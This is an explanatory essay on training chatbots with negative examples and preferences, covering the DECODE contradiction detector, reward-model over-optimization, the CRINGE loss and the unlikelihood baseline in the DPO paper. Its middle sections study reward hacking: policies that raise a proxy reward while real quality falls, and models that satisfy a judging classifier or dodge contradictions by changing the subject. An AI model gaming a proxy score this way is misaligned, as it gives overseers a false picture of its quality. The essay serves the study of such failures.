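A detector with many false alarms can still help with re-ranking, because re-ranking uses only the order of the candidates' scores, not the 0.5 threshold. Nie and colleagues applied the utterance-pair detector to candidate replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. They generated the candidates by beam search, with ten per reply, and by top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the k most probable (here 40) and so gives more varied replies.

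The preprint and the version published in 2021 report the experiment on different samples. The preprint mixed points in conversations where BlenderBot had contradicted itself with points where it had not. The published version used only the 76 points where it had. Contradictions are therefore much more common in both samples than in ordinary conversation. Each cell below gives the share of chosen replies that the detector flagged, followed by the share that people judged contradictory.

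| How the reply was chosen | Mixed sample | Earlier contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% / 38.3% | 69.7% / 84.2% |
| Beam search with re-ranking | 22.7% / 32.0% | 46.1% / 55.3% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% / 31.8% | 42.1% / 69.7% |
| Top-k sampling with re-ranking | 1.1% / 25.6% | 2.6% / 39.5% |
| Most probable of 20 samples | 29.6% / 29.0% | 39.5% / 55.3% |

In the mixed sample, re-ranking the top-k replies reduced the contradictions flagged by the detector from 29.0% to 1.1%, but those found by people fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's figures are too optimistic because the same model chose and evaluated the replies.

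Re-ranking worked better where BlenderBot had contradicted itself before, since there was more to correct. The share of replies that people judged contradictory fell from 69.7% to 39.5%, a reduction of 43%. With only 76 cases, the evidence is not very strong. The p-value was 0.023 when three judges had to agree on a contradiction, but 0.051 when only two did. Choosing the reply to which BlenderBot gave the highest probability, without a detector, achieved nearly half of the improvement in both samples (last row of the table).

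The detector's score is a proxy for what the developer wants, a reply that people would find consistent. Choosing replies by this score also selects for the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 32 of 40 candidates contradict an earlier statement and that the detector misses a quarter of contradictions. It leaves eight contradictions unflagged, along with at most eight consistent replies. The chosen reply will pass the detector's test but has at least a 50% chance of being a contradiction.

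If this explanation is correct, the gap between the detector's figures and people's judgements should be smaller when the candidates are more alike. The beam search results fit this. Nie and colleagues noticed that the ten candidates were often slight rewordings of one another, so if one was contradictory, many of the others were too. Re-ranking reduced the detector's figure by 40% and the human figure by 16% in the mixed sample, and reduced both by 34% in the other sample. The gap was much wider in both samples with top-k sampling, which produced more varied candidates.

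### Over-optimization of reward models

Reward models are proxies too, and a policy can improve its score from one while its responses get worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

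In a separate test of their reward models, labelers edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in the test scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by writing longer summaries.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in more detail. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy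 score kept rising.

They tested two kinds of optimization, PPO and best-of-n, which is re-ranking with n sampled responses. They measured its strength by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2.7 for 40 samples and 10 for 60,000. The gold score $R$ followed these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

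The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, so it was a prediction rather than a curve fitted afterwards.

Gao and colleagues explain the results through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In the simplest case, the proxy score equals the true score plus independent random noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, widens the gap between the scores, but the true score still improves. A decline needs another cause, which Gao and colleagues mostly attribute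 to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but answers longer than any in that data may not be.

People found fewer contradictions after re-ranking with DECODE, but the improvement was much smaller than the detector measured. That pattern matches regressional Goodhart. Nie and colleagues did not increase the number of candidates, so the experiment cannot rule out that people would eventually judge the responses to be worse.

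Larger reward models and more training data both made over-optimization less severe in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. The experiments' main limitation is that the gold standard is itself a model, so they leave out errors in human judgement, and the two reward models may share mistakes that a person would notice.

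### Research on over-optimization up to 2026

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted these models' win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

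One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it stays accurate on the responses the policy now produces. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that dividing training into $k$ rounds, with the reward model retrained each round, raises the final gold score in proportion to $\log k$. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a method that retrained the reward model reached a higher gold score than PPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty. But retraining does not seem to be a complete solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and cites evidence that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows it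 with diminishing returns.

More data also raises the gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

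Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training a policy. They leave experiments with policy training and human preferences to future work. The most precise measurements of over-optimization therefore still use a reward model as the ground truth, and the evidence from human judges is less detailed.

### Contradiction detectors compared with reward models

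Both models give a response a score that developers can use to choose among candidates, but they learn it from different labels.

| | Contradiction detector trained on DECODE | Reward model for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | This reply contradicts an earlier line | This response is better than that one |
| What the score measures | One fault | Overall quality |
| Loss | $-\log \hat{y}$ for a contradiction, $-\log(1-\hat{y})$ for any other reply | $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ |
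| Main uses | Evaluation and re-ranking | Re-ranking and reinforcement learning |

Because DECODE's labels are absolute, a detector trained on them can reject every candidate, whereas a reward model can do so only if someone sets its zero point by hand. This advantage is limited, though, because the meaning of the detector's score depends on how common contradictions are. The detector learned from data in which half the dialogues were contradictory. If its probabilities were accurate for such data, then in conversations where 4% of replies are contradictions, a reply would need a score of about 0.96 to be more likely than not a contradiction.

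A detector also misses every fault other than contradiction. "That's nice" contradicts almost nothing, so re-ranking by the detector alone could favour empty replies. Nie and colleagues report only how often the chosen replies were contradictory, so we don't know whether they were also duller. A reward model can penalise dullness, but it combines all faults and merits into one score. A response that contradicts itself may still score highest if it is better in other ways, or if the reward model overvalues something such as length.

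Re-ranking leaves the chatbot unchanged, and the number of candidates limits how much the detector's errors can affect the result. PPO has no such limit, since each update starts from an already altered policy and can move it further from the responses on which the reward model was trained. But when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence, they behaved much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Reward models are also used for re-ranking, and a detector's score could in principle be used as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that high average accuracy is not enough in a reward model, because optimization favors responses whose scores are too high, and this applies to detectors too.

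Earlier dialogue research clearly influenced DECODE. Nie and colleagues cite Dialogue NLI for the idea of treating consistency as a relation between sentences, and they use it as a baseline. Jason Weston co-wrote both papers. Welleck and colleagues had already used a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI to re-rank a chatbot's replies. DECODE also reuses conversations from ConvAI2.

DECODE's detector resembles a reward model, but the citations do not link the two. Nie and colleagues cite no work on RLHF or reward models, and Gao and colleagues do not cite DECODE. Re-ranking by a learned score was common enough for both groups to arrive at it separately. Stiennon and colleagues thank Douwe Kiela, one of the researchers behind DECODE, for feedback on their paper. They do not say what the feedback concerned, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that either project took an idea from the other.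 DECODE's documented connection to preference optimization is its data, which later researchers used to train chatbots with CRINGE, a loss for negative examples that was then extended to preference pairs.

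## CRINGE: a dialogue loss extended to preference pairs

CRINGE, short for ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration, is a loss for training chatbots on negative examples. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, tested it on DECODE and two other dialogue tasks. A year later, three of the same researchers and a colleague extended it to preference pairs and compared it with PPO and DPO. This extension is the clearest documented link between negative examples in dialogue and preference optimization. Jason Weston co-wrote the unlikelihood, DECODE and CRINGE papers, and the loss for pairs includes the original CRINGE loss. The three dialogue projects also shared software, as all of them are on the project list of ParlAI, a framework for dialogue research.

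### How the loss treats one token

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of an unwanted token but does not control which tokens become more probable. Shaojie Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that these may be rare or unsuitable tokens. To reduce repetition, they trained a model to score the correct next token above the tokens just before it. This requires knowing the correct token, which human-written text supplies. In a contradictory reply, nobody has marked what the speaker should have said at each step, so Adolphs and colleagues take a substitute from the model's own predictions.

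For each token of a bad reply, the model computes its logits as usual. The method sets the unwanted token aside and keeps the k tokens with the highest remaining logits (Adolphs and colleagues used k = 5). It draws one of these at random, with the more probable ones more likely to be drawn, and trains the model to score it above the unwanted token. If $s^-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s^+$ that of the substitute, the loss is

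$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

In the earlier example, someone who does not like running replies "I love running". The following logits are invented. After "I", the model gives "love" a logit of 3, "hate" 2, "like" 1 and "prefer" 0, and k is 3. Excluding "love", the chances of drawing the other three are 67%, 24% and 9%. If "hate" is drawn, the loss is log(1 + e), or 1.31. The gradient lowers the logit of "love" and raises that of "hate" by the same amount. Once "love" has fallen to 1 and "hate" has risen to 4, the loss is 0.05, and training on this comparison has almost no further effect.

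But the draw could also be "like". The loss would then be 2.13, and training would make "I like running" more probable, although it contradicts the speaker just as much. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model being good enough to suggest reasonable substitutes. Like the unlikelihood loss, CRINGE also penalises the harmless "I", and it too is combined with likelihood training on positive examples:

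$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}$$

The CRINGE term has the same form as a reward model's loss, with the logits of two tokens in place of the scores of two responses. This is only a resemblance, as Adolphs and colleagues cite InstructGPT but present their loss as a generalization of Jiang's. They also point out that a ranking may contain no good responses, and they restrict their own work to replies labelled good or bad.

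### Training on the model's own replies

After the first round of training, the model writes new replies to the contexts in its training data. A classifier trained on the original examples labels each reply good or bad. Adolphs and colleagues add the labeled replies to the data and train the model again. They stop after two rounds, though the procedure allows more.

The new negative examples in the second round are mistakes that the model has made. This addresses a weakness of collected examples, since a person who writes a contradiction for DECODE may produce one that a chatbot would never say. The earlier unlikelihood work on repetition had a similar second stage, but a program could detect repetition by counting n-grams. Detecting contradictions requires a classifier, whose mistakes become part of the training data. Adolphs and colleagues compare this classifier to the reward model in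 RLHF.

### Results on DECODE

One of the methods they compared with CRINGE was Director, a chatbot design that Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) introduced in *DIRECTOR*. It adds a second output layer to the language model, which estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the reply would still be acceptable if that token came next. When writing, the chatbot multiplies each token's ordinary probability by this estimate raised to a chosen power. A likely next word such as "love" can therefore score lower than "hate" if the second layer rates it as less acceptable. Because both layers share one network, a reply in the contradiction test took 0.19 seconds, about as long as for an ordinary chatbot. Two methods that used a separate classifier to score candidate tokens took more than seven seconds. Director's main disadvantage is that it changes the model's architecture,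 whereas CRINGE changes only the loss.

For the DECODE test, Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot on DECODE's contradictory and ordinary replies, along with other conversations. The models then replied to DECODE dialogues, and a classifier judged whether each reply was coherent (free of contradictions). The table also shows F1 on ConvAI2, which measures how many words a reply shares with a human one. The last column comes from a separate experiment on toxic language, in which the models replied to abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions.

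| Method | Replies classified coherent | F1 on ConvAI2 (DECODE experiment) | Replies classified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot | 79.3% | 18.0 | 59.4% |
| Re-ranking | 87.0% | 17.1 | 74.6% |
| Unlikelihood | 92.3% | 18.0 | 86.7% |
| Director | 94.7% | 17.4 | 95.2% |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3% | 18.4 | 94.5% |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 96.5% | 18.4 | 99.9% |

With two rounds of CRINGE, 3.5% of replies were classified as contradictory, less than half the 7.7% for unlikelihood training. CRINGE's lead over Director is less certain. It is 1.8 points here, but Arora and colleagues had reported a larger gap between two versions of Director, 92.1% for the basic version and 94.2% with an extra regularization term. The re-ranking figures also come from their experiments. Their baseline and re-ranker both had an F1 of 17.1, so re-ranking did not lower F1, although the table might suggest it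 did.

F1 is a weak check on quality, as the ConvAI2 competition had shown. Moreover, Adolphs and colleagues measured it on ConvAI2 conversations, so it could not show whether the models had become evasive on DECODE. One of their sample dialogues suggests that this can happen. A speaker can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, and the other person hopes they won't come home broke. The baseline replies that it doesn't really gamble much, which is a contradiction. The CRINGE model avoids the contradiction by changing the subject. It replies, "That's a good way to look at it!" and asks about hobbies.

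### The classifier that judged the replies

Adolphs and colleagues reused the judging classifier, which Arora and colleagues describe as independent. According to the appendix of the Director paper, it was trained on DECODE, the same dataset used to train the chatbots, and had the same architecture and settings as the re-ranker. Such classifiers partly rely on superficial features of the written contradictions, so a chatbot trained on the same examples could learn to avoid those features and score well without becoming as consistent as its score suggests. Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings for the contradiction test, so 96.5% may overestimate how often people would find the replies consistent.

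In the toxicity experiment, the same classifier labelled the replies for the second round of training and scored the final model, so the increase from 94.5% to 99.9% partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy that classifier. Results from the Perspective API, a separate toxicity-scoring service, support some of the improvement. On that measure, CRINGE rose from 97.5% after one round to 99.9% after two, compared with 93.8% for unlikelihood and 100% for Director.

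For contradictions, Adolphs and colleagues do not state which classifier labelled the replies for the second round. The result after one round does not depend on that classifier, because no classifier had yet labelled any training data. CRINGE scored 95.3% after that round, three points above unlikelihood, and the second round added 1.2 points, so most of the advantage on DECODE came from the loss itself.

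### Feedback from people who used the chatbots

The third experiment used broader labels from Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search (FITS), a collection of about 22,000 conversations in which people talked with chatbots and marked each reply as good or bad. Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot that can search the internet, and measured F1 against replies written by people.

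The original chatbot had an average F1 of 14.9, and re-ranking raised it to 16.0. Unlikelihood training and the best variant of Director both reached 17.5, and CRINGE reached 17.8 with either one or two rounds. The second round raised test-set F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on topics that had appeared in training, but lowered it from 18.4 to 17.8 on new topics, where unlikelihood training did best with 18.5. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the second round may have caused some overfitting. The perplexity of human replies also rose, from 9.5 to 10.8, compared with 9.1 for unlikelihood training.

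CRINGE's lead was therefore smaller when the labels covered every kind of fault. A difference of 0.3 in word overlap is too small to show that people would prefer CRINGE's replies. The comparison did not include a model trained only on the good replies, so it does not show how much the bad replies contributed to the gain over the original chatbot.

CRINGE was also practical at a much larger scale. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) used it to train BlenderBot 3x, a new version of Meta's 175-billion-parameter chatbot BlenderBot 3. The public had held over 353,000 conversations with the earlier version and could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels were noisy. Crowdworkers rated as good 53% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical and 38% of those flagged as off topic. Treating every thumbs-down as a negative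 example would have trained the model to avoid many acceptable replies.

Xu and colleagues instead trained a model on both crowdworkers' judgements and the user feedback, and used its labels for CRINGE. In the final evaluation, 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies were good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3x had also learned from many new conversations, so the improvement cannot be credited to the loss alone.

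### From labelled replies to preference pairs

By late 2023, developers of assistants mostly collected preference pairs. The simplest way to apply CRINGE to them is to treat every chosen response as good and every rejected response as bad. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, call this Binary CRINGE. They also developed Pairwise CRINGE, which takes account of how the two responses compare. It starts from the gap between their log-probabilities:

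$$M = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

The paper calls this gap a margin, but unlike the margin in DPO it involves no reference model. The gap determines the size of a gate $g$, which multiplies the whole loss for the pair:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}(y_w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)\big)$$

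The constant $b$ sets the gap at which the gate equals 0.5, and $\tau$ determines how gradually it closes. For the first round on human preferences, Xu and colleagues used $b$ = −10 and $\tau$ = 10. If the rejected response is ahead by 30 in log-probability, the gate is 0.88 and the pair receives nearly the full loss. Once the chosen response is ahead by 10, the gate is 0.12, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

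These figures use the formula, which sums the log-probabilities of all tokens. The code printed in the paper averages them instead, so the gaps are much smaller. With the same constants, average gaps of −1 and 1 would give gates of 0.29 and 0.25, which are nearly the same. If the experiments used the printed code, the description of a loss that switches on and off fits the first round poorly.

Because the gate multiplies the loss, training can also reduce the total by widening the gap, which closes the gate. This adds a gradient that raises the probability of the whole chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Xu and colleagues see this as combining CRINGE's token-level comparisons with the comparison of whole responses in methods such as DPO. A version with a simple on/off switch has no such gradient and performed worse.

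This makes it harder to tell how much the original CRINGE term contributed. Its weight $\alpha$ was only 0.005 or 0.01 in the experiments on human preferences, so much of the effect may have come from the gradient through the gate. A version with $\alpha$ set to zero would have tested this, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

### Repetition as a preference

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on repetition, the fault the unlikelihood loss was invented to fix. They had GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, continue each passage twice, once with greedy decoding and once with a decoding rule that blocks repeated n-grams. If the greedy continuation repeated a three-token run, it became the rejected response and the other became the chosen one. This produced 49,285 preference pairs, labeled by checking the greedy continuation for repetition rather than by comparing the two responses.

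The original model had 15.2 repeats per continuation, compared with 0.9 in human text. DPO and Pairwise CRINGE both came close to the human figure, and Binary CRINGE was slightly behind. Pairwise CRINGE had a slightly higher F1, which measures word overlap with human text, than DPO. After one round, its F1 was 0.124, against 0.117 for the original model and 0.113 for Binary CRINGE. Comparing the two continuations in a pair gave better results than labeling each as good or bad, even though a program could label each one on its own.

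### Comparison with PPO and DPO on AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm is a benchmark for methods that train models to follow instructions. It supplies 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 instructions with preference pairs labelled by people, and 20,000 instructions without responses. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, and had a language model compare Llama's responses to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama won 36.7% of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues also evaluated a PPO model that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained, and it won 48.5%. The table gives the win rates of the models that Xu and colleagues trained, averaged over three runs.

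| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE with an on/off switch | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Binary CRINGE scored well above supervised fine-tuning even though it treated every rejected response as bad. Part of that gain may come from the chosen responses, which it also trained on. Using the same pairs with a gradual gate added another six points in the first round, more than any difference between Pairwise CRINGE and DPO.

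For the second round, the model wrote four responses to each of the 20,000 extra instructions. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst responses to each instruction formed a new preference pair. Xu and colleagues added these pairs to the original ones and trained again from the supervised model. Iterative DPO follows the same steps with the DPO loss. The original CRINGE loop labelled each response separately, so it could mark every response to a prompt as bad, whereas taking the best and worst of four always yields a chosen response, even if all four are poor.

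In the paper's main comparison, Pairwise CRINGE after two rounds (54.7%) leads DPO after one (50.2%) by 4.5 points. With equal numbers of rounds, the lead is 1.8 points after the first and 1.1 after the second. A second round of DPO therefore closes about three quarters of the gap that would otherwise seem to come from the new loss. The second round also adds new instructions and a reward model, which ordinary DPO does not use, so the benefit does not come only from training twice.

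The remaining lead over iterative DPO could easily be due to chance. On 805 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and averaging three runs removes only some of that noise because all three use the same prompts. In a separate comparison using preferences simulated by language models, Pairwise CRINGE won 50.6% after one round and 54.5% after two, while PPO and DPO each won 46.8%. But the PPO and DPO figures came from single runs by AlpacaFarm's developers, and the comparison did not include iterative DPO.

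The iterative loop may have been CRINGE's more useful contribution. Xu and colleagues explicitly credit CRINGE for the loop, which they applied to DPO. Their claim that CRINGE was the first to show that iterative alignment can work well seems too strong, since Adolphs and colleagues themselves cite earlier iterative work on summaries and dialogue, along with the unlikelihood study. Xu and colleagues also mention that Wei Xiong and colleagues studied an iterative form of DPO at about the same time, so iteration could have reached DPO without CRINGE.

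I found no use or re-test of Pairwise CRINGE from 2025 or 2026, though I could easily have missed a small one. The evidence for the loss still comes mainly from these 2023 experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model.

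## The "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper, and how the losses differ

Before Xu and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues had compared DPO with a loss for negative examples in the paper that introduced DPO. They called this baseline "unlikelihood" and cited the repetition study by Welleck and colleagues. The baseline produced nonsense on two of the paper's three tasks. But the loss they describe minimizes likelihood by lowering log p of the rejected response directly. Once a response has become improbable, this loss behaves very differently from the one Welleck and colleagues used, minus log(1 − p).

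### How the baseline performed

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens from IMDb reviews and had GPT-2 Large write four continuations of each. Each set of four gave six preference pairs, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive continuation in each pair. The classifier also provided the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained and how far it moved the model from its starting point.

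This comparison took 22 training runs. The researchers varied one setting for each method, such as $\beta$ for DPO and, for the unlikelihood baseline, the weight $\alpha$ on the rejected response (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). They tested the models every 100 training steps and plotted average reward against KL divergence from the starting model. DPO reached the highest reward while keeping the divergence low. Testing this often helps unstable methods, because a run that later breaks down still contributes its earlier results.

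The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions in a dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues left the unlikelihood baseline out of both because its responses were generally meaningless. They print two of its summaries. The first, for a post about a woman who took a day to answer text messages, is the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated for many lines. The second, for a post about accidentally kicking an old woman, has a few relevant words before it also starts repeating "when".

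### Which loss the baseline used

An appendix to the DPO paper describes the baseline as maximizing the log-probability of the chosen response while minimizing that of the rejected one. The first loss below writes this out with the weight $\alpha$. The second, which the baseline did not use, instead applies the loss of Welleck and colleagues to the tokens of the rejected response.

$$-\log p(y_w \mid x) + \alpha \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

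$$-\log p(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\big)$$

The second loss can never fall below zero, but the first has no minimum because $\log p(y_l \mid x)$ can decrease without limit. A small $\alpha$ only slows the decrease. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless text to "unconstrained likelihood minimization", which accurately describes the first loss.

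Another passage supports the literal reading of the appendix. In their analysis of DPO's gradient, Rafailov and colleagues warn that the model can degenerate if the method leaves out the weight that DPO gives to each pair, and they cite the same two printed samples as evidence. Without that weight, DPO's update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one by equal steps, which is the same update that the first loss gives with $\alpha$ = 1. A little doubt remains, because the appendix might be loosely worded and the paper prints code for DPO but not for the baseline.

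The failure of the DPO paper's baseline is therefore weak evidence against the original unlikelihood loss. Other experiments had applied that loss to whole replies without such a collapse. When Li and colleagues used it on contradictions, perplexity on ordinary conversation hardly rose. In the first CRINGE paper, a chatbot trained with unlikelihood on DECODE shared as many words with human replies as the baseline chatbot did.

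In a less familiar experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised random tokens in the model's own continuations instead of repeated ones. Penalising 90% of the tokens comes close to treating the whole continuation as rejected. The number of different tokens in the continuations fell from 10,600 to 5,300, and greedy decoding was as repetitive as before. But perplexity on human text rose only from 24.6 to 26.5. Half of the updates at this stage were ordinary likelihood training, which probably helped to limit the damage.

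The DPO paper therefore leaves open whether the original loss would have produced good summaries. Later papers do not seem to mention the mismatch, although a remark in a footnote or an appendix would be easy to miss.

### The push on an unwanted token

The difference between the losses is easiest to see in the gradient for a single token. Let $p$ be the probability of an unwanted token and $a$ its logit. For the softmax function, $\partial p/\partial a = p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

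$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log p = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

Training moves the logit against the gradient. Unlikelihood therefore pushes it down in proportion to $p$, and likelihood minimization in proportion to $1-p$.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push under unlikelihood | Push under likelihood minimization |
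|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the token's probability is 0.5, the two losses push equally hard. At 0.01, likelihood minimization pushes 99 times harder, although the model would hardly ever produce the token. It is also weakest when the model is almost certain to produce the token, which is when the problem is worst.

Both losses raise the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit of a token with probability $p_i$ rises by $p_i$ under likelihood minimization and by $p_i \cdot p/(1-p)$ under unlikelihood. At any one step, the unlikelihood gradient therefore has the same direction as the likelihood minimization gradient but is multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, the odds of the unwanted token.

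This difference becomes enormous over many steps. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and we run 1,000 steps of gradient descent directly on the logits with a learning rate of 0.1, unlikelihood reduces the unwanted token's probability to about 0.005. Likelihood minimization reduces it to less than one in $10^{80}$. The probability was negligible long before that, but the loss kept falling at nearly the same rate.

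In a real network, the logits cannot change independently, because the same weights produce the predictions for every context. Continuing to suppress a token whose probability is already near zero changes those weights and can worsen unrelated predictions. The repeated "when" is the kind of damage we would expect, but two samples are too few to establish the cause.

### When DPO stops pushing

DPO also lowers log p of the rejected response, so it needs something to stop it. Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient of its loss for one pair is

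$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the naive update, and the factor in front is the weight that Rafailov and colleagues found to be important. It depends only on the margin. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the default in their experiments, it takes these values:

| Margin | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 |
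| 0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.0007 |

Training starts at a margin of zero. By a margin of 50, the weight has fallen to about a seventieth of its initial value, and the pair has little further influence. If the margin becomes negative, the weight rises towards its maximum of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ raises the initial weight but makes it fall faster as the margin grows. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta$ = 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.00002 at a margin of 20.

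These figures are a more reliable guide to each pair's influence relative to other pairs than to the size of the actual update. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so if the weights of all pairs shrink together, the optimizer partly compensates and the model keeps changing.

Unlikelihood training therefore stops pushing down an unwanted token once the token is improbable. DPO stops once the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses is much wider than at the start of training, because its weight depends on that change and not on the rejected response's probability alone.

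This matters most for rejected responses that were already improbable. Suppose the model gives each token of one rejected response a probability of 0.14 and each token of another a probability of 0.0025. Unlikelihood pushes the tokens of the first response 56 times harder. DPO starts both pairs with a weight of 0.05, and its push on each token is this weight times $1-p$. That gives 0.043 for the first response and 0.050 for the second, so DPO pushes slightly harder on the less likely response.

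### Single tokens and whole responses

The unlikelihood loss is a sum of penalties on individual tokens. This is true even of the version that Welleck and colleagues call "sequence-level", so named because it uses complete continuations generated by the model.

A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total probability of about $10^{-26}$. Applying $-\log(1 - p)$ to that total would give a gradient of practically zero, since almost any full response is already improbable. DPO avoids this problem by summing the changes in log-probability over each response. It then computes one weight for the pair and applies it to every token.

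The earlier example of "I love running" shows what this does to individual words. Suppose again that the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "love" 0.05 and "running" 0.7. The last two columns of the table give DPO's push at the start of training, first from the rejected reply alone and then with "I hate running" as the chosen response. The scale of a push depends on settings such as $\alpha$ and the learning rate, so only the pattern within a column is informative.

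| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood | DPO, rejected reply alone | DPO, whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0 |
| love | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| running | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Unlikelihood puts the least pressure on the contradictory word, "love", while DPO puts the most on it. DPO puts no pressure on "I", because both replies begin with that word and the two gradients cancel exactly.

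Adding likelihood training on "I hate running" to the unlikelihood loss has a slightly different effect. With $\alpha$ = 1, the good reply pushes "I" up by 0.4 and the bad one pushes it down by 0.6. The two balance only when the probability of "I" has fallen to 0.5, or $1/(1+\alpha)$ in general. A harmless word that appears equally often in good and bad replies therefore moves towards this arbitrary probability unless other training text corrects it.

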